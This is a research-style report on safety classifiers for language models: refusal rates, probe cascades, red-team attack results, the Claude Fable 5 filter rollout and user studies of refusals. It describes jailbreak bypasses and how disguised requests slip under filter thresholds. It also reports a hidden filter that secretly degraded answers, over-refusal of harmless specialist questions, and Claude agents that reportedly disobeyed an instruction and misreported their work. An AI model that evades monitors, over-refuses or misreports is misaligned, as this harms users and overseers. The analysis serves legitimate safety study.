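Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of rules, which they call a constitution, for what their filters should block and allow. The chemical weapons version restricts topics such as buying and purifying controlled chemicals, and permits topics such as school chemistry and the chemistry of baking. It also permits harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because these filters were meant to guard only against chemical weapons.

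A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for every rule. The researchers removed accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the examples to produce more, and added harmless text from contractors. Adding examples of permitted topics improved the detection of attacks by over 40%, because the filters learned from them where the boundary between permitted and prohibited topics lay.

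An input filter reads the prompt, and an output filter scores the answer token by token. When training the output filter, the researchers at first corrected the score at each token separately, then relied more and more on the highest score so far, because one high score is enough to end an answer. They ran about 10,000 attacks to check whether the filter reacts in time. In 1.17% of them, the output filter stopped the answer only after the answer had revealed something harmful.

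### From 44% to 0.38 points

The prototype that refused about 44% of traffic covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, and the researchers had deliberately favoured resistance to attacks. They invited 405 people to attack it for money. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody submitted an attack that got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later counted one attack in its bug bounty programme that worked across many questions. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training and 0.5% succeeded with both filters added.

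The later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A less prominent result in the same paper allows a better comparison. The researchers also applied their improved training methods to the prototype's own rules, and the resulting filters had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic and let through fewer of the sampled attacks than the prototype did. Refusals fell by a factor of about 25 with no measured loss of robustness, so most of the 44% came from an immature filter and wasn't necessary for safety. However, the attackers had targeted the prototype and might have found other weaknesses in its successor.

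The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The increase equals 19 conversations, so sampling error alone is about 0.17 points in either direction. In automated tests, the same filters reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%.

The design also required a low refusal rate, so the thresholds had to keep false positives within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filters could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 points for conversations with several turns, and the rate for single questions could be at most 5%. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the filters could raise the rate by at most 5 points. An increase of 0.38 points on ordinary traffic is close to the first limit.

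Sharma and colleagues estimated that the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on Anthropic's prices per token and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in the prompt and 600 in the answer. The overhead could be quite different for a service with short prompts and long answers.

### Chemistry questions

The same filters made far more mistakes on advanced chemistry than on ordinary traffic.

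| Test material | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without filters |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, besides the 3.6% that the model refused |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The false positive rate on GPQA is close to the story filter's, but a chemist gets no answer when the filter blocks their question.

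Few people ask an assistant exam questions, so 26% isn't the rate working chemists would experience. The WildChat conversations are more realistic, and the filters blocked about nine times as large a share of them as of general traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, since the researchers selected conversations about chemistry without checking that they were harmless.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the filters had too little chemistry knowledge to distinguish advanced questions from dangerous ones. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both exams when robustness was held at 20%. But the complete system was far more robust than that, and large classifiers' false positive rates could be less encouraging at a strict threshold.

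### A cheap filter before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads the prompt and answer together. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute, so they placed a filter that needs less compute in front of it.

The cheaper filter cost about a third as much per exchange as the stronger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of using the stronger filter on everything. The cheaper filter accounted for 77% of that average, so any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

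The final system uses a *linear probe*. For every token, a language model computes numbers called activations, and the probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a public model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

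The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores (in log-odds) to decide whether to refuse. The complete system refused 0.05% of traffic, so it allowed about 99% of the exchanges that the probe had flagged. The combination works well partly because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, and some of this bias may remain because the probe's score has a weight of 55% in the final decision.

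The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as serious if it obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious attacks found | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
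| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The redesign itself reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to 0.05% in the final system. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38 points of the 2025 paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. These rates are similar largely because the researchers calibrated the main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Improvements in the classifiers could then reduce computation or increase robustness while leaving the refusal rate roughly unchanged.

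The refusal rates also come from different periods, and the systems guarded different models. An appendix describes all four as rates from the first week after deployment. But according to the main text, the researchers measured the final system throughout December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores real traffic without blocking anything. This kind of test can't show how users react to being refused.

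The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table, because so few attacks succeeded. If the first and last systems were equally robust, the successful attacks would still split at least as unevenly as 13 to 1 about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced half of the test questions before testing the last two systems.

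The reduction in compute is much clearer. If the older design added about 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer, as in the 2025 paper, the final one would add less than 1%. Only part of the saving comes from the two-stage arrangement. The third system uses 5.4 times less compute than the second, but a newer, more efficient classifier alone accounts for a factor of three.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first detects content on a topic, such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then examines that content.

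### Two thresholds for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's filters against requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell from harmless ones because people who defend computer systems ask about the same weaknesses as people who attack them. The filters check only prompts, not answers.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can't refuse anything without the second stage, whereas Google's cascade uses the probe's score alone to pass prompts at or below a lower threshold and flag those at or above an upper threshold. Only prompts that score between the two go to a general language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a filter.

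To set the thresholds, the researchers start with a hypothetical system in which Gemini classifies every prompt. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of its scoring scale, treating the lowest-scoring prompts as harmless and the highest-scoring as harmful. At each step they choose the end that adds less error per Gemini call saved. The error can even fall, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Gemini gets wrong. The best combination sent fewer than a tenth of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide.

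The developers weighted each type of error by how much it mattered to them. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on borderline security questions 2, so one extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counts as much as 25 points on borderline ones. The developers reasoned that attacks are rare and that a filter should almost never block ordinary users but may occasionally block a harmless security question.

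Kramár and colleagues also published results with the weight of missed attacks reduced from 5 to 1, which favours a more lenient threshold. The table shows both versions of their chosen probe and, for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash judging every prompt.

| Error | Probe, weight 5 | Probe, weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
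| Borderline questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Borderline conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks in conversations missed | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |

With the higher weight, the probe misses about half as many attacks in short prompts but flags more than three times as many ordinary short prompts. Its false positive rate on borderline questions is almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. The figures for borderline text are rough, because the published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 149 questions and 61 conversations. If those sizes are right, 11.5% is seven conversations and 1.6% is one.

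Long prompts need a separate target because a filter can do well on short text and fail on long text. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, since a few harmful sentences hardly affect such an average. Another probe used the highest scores in the prompt and missed none, but it flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. The developers chose a compromise, a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

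These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many live requests these probes flag or how many harmless requests users lose as a result.

### Behind an average refusal rate

As with dialects, a low average refusal rate can hide a high rate among specialists. Suppose one request in 500 comes from a specialist in a sensitive field, and the filter refuses a quarter of those requests and nothing else. The overall rate is then 0.05%, the same as for Anthropic's final system. Cunningham and colleagues don't break that figure down by subject, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its refusals are that concentrated.

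Refusals by models themselves also appear to be concentrated in this way. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an Anthropic document, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless test requests, mainly those about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that when the company released Claude Fable 5, it expected many false positives, particularly among biology users.

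A refusal rate also doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct. At a rate of 0.05%, a filter refuses 50 of 100,000 requests, and any number of those 50 could be attempts to get help with a weapon. Anthropic describes the 0.38-point increase as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the 2025 paper is based on a random sample of conversations from live traffic, and the paper doesn't report a check of which ones were harmless. A developer could find out by having experts read a sample of the refused requests, including some from each sensitive subject.

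Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that built the filters. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government institutes for AI security and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, but report no outside check of its refusal rates. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of a company's traffic, but they can submit public exam questions such as those in GPQA, and the 2025 paper found its largest losses on such questions.

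In a 2026 system card, the report it publishes with a new model, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in its programming tool. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. This seems to result from the model's own training rather than from a filter.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, it was about equally capable, so they cancelled roughly one generation's improvement in this field. Some of that loss is presumably intended, because skills that help an attacker also raise scores on such tests. The overall result doesn't separate those skills from ones that only a defender would need.

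## Claude Fable 5, a public model with deliberately broad filters

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had ever offered to the public. More precise filters weren't ready, so the company used ones it knew were too strict. Over the next three months, it made one filter stricter after the US government intervened, and loosened others. Nearly all the figures on these changes come from Anthropic.

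### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 has the same generator as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5 with the filters on and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected *distillation* (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model).

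Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-funded groups and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models were more accurate than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore fell back on most requests about biology and chemistry. In a later post, Anthropic estimated that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

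Users soon found mistakes in the filtering. The day after the launch, a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. By the time Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* appeared, the same question got a normal answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Such examples show that the filters made elementary mistakes, but not how often, because people share surprising failures and not ordinary answers.

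The company's own figure is that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with fifty, and it doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Like the average refusal rates of other filters, it can also be low even when specialists, in this case biologists, are heavily affected.

The consequences of a flag also depended on how people accessed the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), programmers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal by default and had to set up any fallback themselves.

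### The same generator with and without filters

Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a generator, their test scores are a rare direct measure of how much filters reduce output quality. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards and Fable 5 with the filters and fallbacks that customers would get.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
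| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The filters made almost no difference to the first two scores. But on the command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.8 on these tasks, and Fable 5 lost 3.7 points of that lead.

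This loss is larger than the share of fallbacks would suggest. If fallbacks had affected tasks at random, and each had simply replaced one model's performance with the other's, the loss would have been about 1.1 points (20.9% of 5.3). The filters may have flagged the tasks where the stronger model had its largest advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have had trouble taking over half-finished work. The extra loss could also be due to chance. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 made 445 attempts each, and if Fable 5 did too, the extra loss is only about 12 attempts.

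Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to lose its advantage on hacking tests. In ExploitBench, where a model has to build attacks on a component of the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In another test, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 behind its own filters. The UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours, but it couldn't yet reliably extract complete attacks when the model launched.

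A standard test of over-refusal would not show how much the fallbacks reduce the quality of answers. Anthropic gave the models harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a service gives its model) and 0.49% with the one used on Claude.ai. Opus 4.8 had the same refusal rate with the Claude.ai prompt. But a request that Opus 4.8 answers on Fable 5's behalf doesn't count as a refusal, so the refusal rate can be low even if there are many fallbacks.

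### A filter that users could not see

At launch, another filter targeted requests about building advanced language models, such as work on the systems that train them or the design of specialised chips. The system made Fable 5's answers to these requests less useful, rather than refusing or switching models, and didn't notify the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original system card, which lists three methods: rewriting the prompt, altering the model's internal activations while it writes, and adjusting a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

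Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up competitors who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Making a model selectively worse had also proved difficult. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, although Anthropic said the version it launched did not increase that distress.

Goldman quotes several researchers and policy experts who objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur,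 a former Anthropic researcher, worried about scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Critics also pointed out that academics might test a degraded model without knowing it.

On 10 June, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the filter. In a statement included in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that it had hidden the filter because users can probe a visible one by rewording a request until the fallback stops, so a visible filter has to be robust against such attempts. Users get no such feedback from a hidden filter, so the developer can aim it more narrowly and have "very few false positives". Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while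 the company refined the filters.

A hidden mistake can do much more harm than a visible one, so the original argument makes sense only if the number of mistakes is all that matters. A researcher who sees a fallback can try another model or report the error, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build an experiment on it and blame the idea when the experiment fails. A visible filter that makes ten times as many mistakes is still the better choice if a hidden mistake does more than ten times as much damage. Secrecy also makes the false positive rate hard to verify, because the people affected don't know they have anything to report.

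The change left open whether Anthropic should restrict such work at all. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wanted the company to drop the whole category. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models. A more accurate filter would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the filter should block.

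### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its announcement, the company defended its safeguards as so strong that many users had complained they were "overly broad" (reproduced on a personal blog, Awesome Capital, 2026).

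The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore regarded the incident as a minor bypass that gave access only to routine defensive work.

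Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. If the company's account of the Amazon report is right, programmers had harmless requests flagged more often so that the filter could block something that several freely available models would do.

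Anthropic also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about how hard the filters are to get past, so it doesn't show how much harmless work they interrupt.

### The safety margin

The post on the redeployment contains Anthropic's fullest explanation of why it blocks requests it believes are harmless. It sorts requests into harmless ones, ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence, and clearly harmful ones. The filters are meant to block the last two groups. They also block probably harmless requests that are close to the ambiguous ones, and Anthropic calls this group a *safety margin*. The margin amounts to a conservative threshold, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

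A margin helps a filter catch harmful requests that happen to look a little safer than they are, and it gives some protection against people who disguise their requests. Suppose everything a developer wants to block has a harm score of at least 0.35, and a typical disguise lowers the score by 0.20. A threshold of 0.30 stops all the undisguised requests but misses a disguised one that scores 0.15. A threshold of 0.10 stops both, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.10 and 0.30. With the lower threshold, anyone who gets slightly past the filter will usually obtain something from the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic put the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

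The width the margin needs depends on how well the filter separates harmless requests from harmful ones and how much disguising a harmful request can change its score. Anthropic's explanation uses diagrams without numbers, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests fall within the margin or how many harmful ones it stops.

### The update of 7 August

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. It had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples. In the company's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors and nurses could expect more help with clinical tasks.

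Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with such work could look much like one for help with a poison.

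The 85% reduction does not show that most of the earlier fallbacks were avoidable unless the new filter still catches harmful requests about as well as the old one. Anthropic said it had verified that the filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that statement gives no detection rate for either filter, and "generally" allows for some misses.

The number of fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests a filter catches. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 990 on harmless requests and 10 on harmful ones. A new filter that causes 150 might catch all 10 harmful requests and wrongly flag 140 harmless ones, or it might catch only 5 and wrongly flag 145. Fallbacks fall by 85% in both cases, but in the second the filter misses half the harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues gave better evidence when they retrained their 2025 prototype, because they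 reported how often sampled attacks succeeded as well as false positives.

Even so, much of the original loss was probably unnecessary for safety. A filter that reacts to "What is protein?" is detecting a subject, not a danger, and better training can correct such mistakes without making it easier to build a weapon. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows that the filter's boundary has moved to let more requests through, which the company attributes to the filter being better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. It published nothing that shows how much of the change came from greater accuracy and how much from a smaller safety margin.

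### What counts as a false positive

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A developer can block fewer harmless requests by training a more accurate filter, narrowing the safety margin or permitting more kinds of work, and the 60% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

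News coverage made the figure even less clear. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session for some users. This is a different quantity, because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistakes. The article also reports 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, which matches the August figure and is probably the same improvement.

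Anthropic's material on Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the filter isn't intended to block, which is a narrower definition than the one in this report. The biology filter is intended to block dual-use research, so diverting a toxicologist's harmless question to the weaker model doesn't count as a false positive. A developer could eliminate every false positive in this narrower sense, and legitimate specialists would still be unable to use the model for their work.

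Fable 5.1 also kept a wider margin for cybersecurity because it was more capable in that field. Its filters made fewer mistakes than those of Fable 5 at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 had also fallen back less often than Fable 5. This pattern follows from the cost rule for thresholds. If a stronger generator makes each harmful request that the filter misses more dangerous, the best threshold is lower. Users of the strongest model will then have harmless requests blocked most often, unless the filter improves as fast as the generator.

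Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. He may have an interest in saying so, since a routing business gains when customers spread their requests over several models. Axios gives no figures on how many customers left.

### Trusted access

Anthropic's main remedy for specialists is *trusted access*, which means checking who users are and relaxing the filters for those who qualify. At launch, it planned to give a small number of life-science researchers the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filter still on. By September, it had set up a biology access programme with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program also gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology filters. The system card recommended using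 Opus 4.8 through a separate Cyber Verification Program for security work that could be used for attack or defence.

Verification helps because the risk of answering a question depends on who asks it. Suppose that when members of the general public ask a certain virology question, one in 500 is malicious, but when verified researchers ask it, only one in 50,000 is. A developer who thinks one harmful answer is as bad as 5,000 refusals should refuse the public and answer the researchers. A filter that reads only the text cannot make this distinction, however accurate it is.

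Applicants to the programmes have to prove who they are and wait for approval, and a student or independent researcher with a legitimate question may not qualify. Verification can also fail, since a criminal might steal a researcher's account or a researcher might misuse their own. Anthropic's announcements don't include the number of applicants, the number accepted or the waiting times, so how much of the loss among specialists the programmes have recovered is unknown.

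Ordinary business customers also gave up some privacy. At launch, Anthropic required them to let it keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days so it could detect new attacks and find false positives. With Fable 5.1, it again allowed eligible customers to use the model with no data retention until it could offer a system that stores the data under the customer's control.

### Suspicions of sabotage in November

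EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026), published on 27 November, describes the hidden filter as though it were still in use and refers to the system card of 9 June. Anthropic had revised that document on 11 June, when it replaced the hidden filter with visible fallbacks.

That same week, developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, which Anthropic denied. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) collects some of the claims. A pixel artist known as Astropulse compared two image models he had built, one with Claude's help and one with the help of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Claude-assisted model still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the other produced clean pictures after 4,000. He also said that Claude had ignored his instructions.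 But this is a single comparison, the two models were built differently, and an ordinary programming error could explain the result.

Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper, published a more detailed complaint. By his account, his team told Claude to keep all the preferences about looks that Keeper's members had stated, but Claude's helper agents classed skin tone as a "protected trait" and removed it. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Kozloski had asked Gemini a leading question, whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and Gemini also summarised the logs he later released.

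If his account is accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and misreported what it had done, but that doesn't mean a filter was involved. According to the logs, the agents applied a rule of their own, and the code lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, whereas June's hidden filter applied to Fable 5 and to the development of language models. The evidence for deliberate sabotage by Anthropic is therefore weak, but because Anthropic has secretly degraded answers before, it will find it harder to convince users that a bad answer is just a mistake.

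Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that AI companies pledge not to degrade or alter answers in selected cases without disclosing it. Outsiders can rarely detect such changes, so the proposal relies on employees, who would have reasonable grounds to blow the whistle if their company broke its pledge.

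## How users judge refusals and partial answers

A refusal rate measures how often a system refuses to answer, but not how much users mind. In votes and experiments, users rate refusals far below ordinary answers, and in one experiment even below wrong ones. They mind partial answers much less, though sometimes only because they don't realise that something is missing. Most refusals in this research came from models trained to refuse, not from separate filters, but in both cases the user gets no answer.

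### Votes on refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, the same pairs used in Pasch's test of model judges. To sort the answers, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and used them to train a small language model, which classified 88% of a held-out set correctly. The labels separate refusals from *disclaimers*, which mention a concern or limitation but still attempt the task.

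| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Outright wins, all votes | Outright wins against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

The table gives no credit for ties, which made up 41% of the votes on ethical refusals. The win rate of 28.5% given earlier is higher because it includes credit for them.

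About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. These refusals had a win rate of 26%, counting ties as half a win, compared with 33.5% for refusals of flagged prompts. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or referred to the subject of the prompt.

The votes can't separate the penalty for refusing from the effect of the kind of prompt that attracts refusals. Comparing two answers to the same prompt helps, but ethical and technical refusals respond to different prompts. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model says it doesn't know, the other may give an outdated or invented price, and the refusal can easily do as well as that. If someone asks for a crude joke and one model declines, the other may tell the joke the user wanted. Ethical refusals could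 therefore lose more often even if users disliked both kinds equally. Some people also send risky prompts just to see whether a model will comply, and they will vote against any refusal.

Refusals can also change what people ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) models users of the same platform as choosing between safe and risky prompts with possible refusals in mind. If someone doesn't ask a question because they expect a refusal, the platform's votes don't reflect the loss.

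### The same prompt, refused and answered

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, separates the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt by using the fact that language models choose their words partly by chance. A model may therefore refuse a request in one conversation and grant the same request in another. Two people, or one person on two occasions, used identical words to ask the chatbot Vicuna-13B for a violent gangster speech. The user left after the chatbot refused but wrote again after it answered.

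Kireyev compared many such conversations from two public collections of chat logs, matching prompts by meaning and by a risk score. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the first reply. To include prompts without a close match, Kireyev used a statistical model to estimate how likely the chatbot was to refuse each one and how likely the user was to continue.

Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. The unadjusted gaps were often much larger. For the chatbot Koala-13B, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, and the remaining 3 could be due to chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so refusals don't cause all of the unadjusted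 gap.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who is asking. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic but by only 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. Continuing doesn't mean that a user is satisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

These figures combine the effects of mistaken and justified refusals, because Kireyev studied only prompts with some sign of risk and didn't separate the two. The method also requires refusals that vary by chance. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, many of them so predictably that Kireyev couldn't estimate the effect precisely. A filter that scores only the prompt is even harder to study, because it always treats identical prompts alike. Logs are therefore least informative about users such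 as the toxicologist, whose question the filter rejects every time.

### The style of a refusal

An experiment can avoid these problems by assigning refusals itself. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, each of the 480 participants used four chatbots, one each for dangerous subjects, offensive language, false information and privacy. The questions sounded innocent, and each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone asking how to make fire without matches, for example, was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Participants saw one of five kinds of response, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

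- a *full answer*
- a *partial answer*, which stays general or vague and doesn't mention that anything is missing
- a *redirection*, which declines but offers related information
- an *explained refusal*, which gives a reason
- a *direct refusal*, which gives none

For half of the participants, the chatbots fully answered harmless requests and withheld at least part of the answer to harmful ones. For the other half, they did the reverse, so people with harmless motives experienced false rejections. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

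| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A direct refusal reduced satisfaction by about 4 points for someone with a harmless motive, while a partial answer reduced it by 1.6. The partial answer therefore avoided roughly 60% of the loss, but explaining the refusal avoided only about 20%.

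Direct refusals bothered participants more when their motive was harmless. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with harmful motives react worse. Their regression has a separate term for whether the chatbot treated the motive correctly, but in this design the motive and the response together determine that. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of correct treatment from the effects of motive and response. The averages in the table don't depend on how the regression divides these effects.

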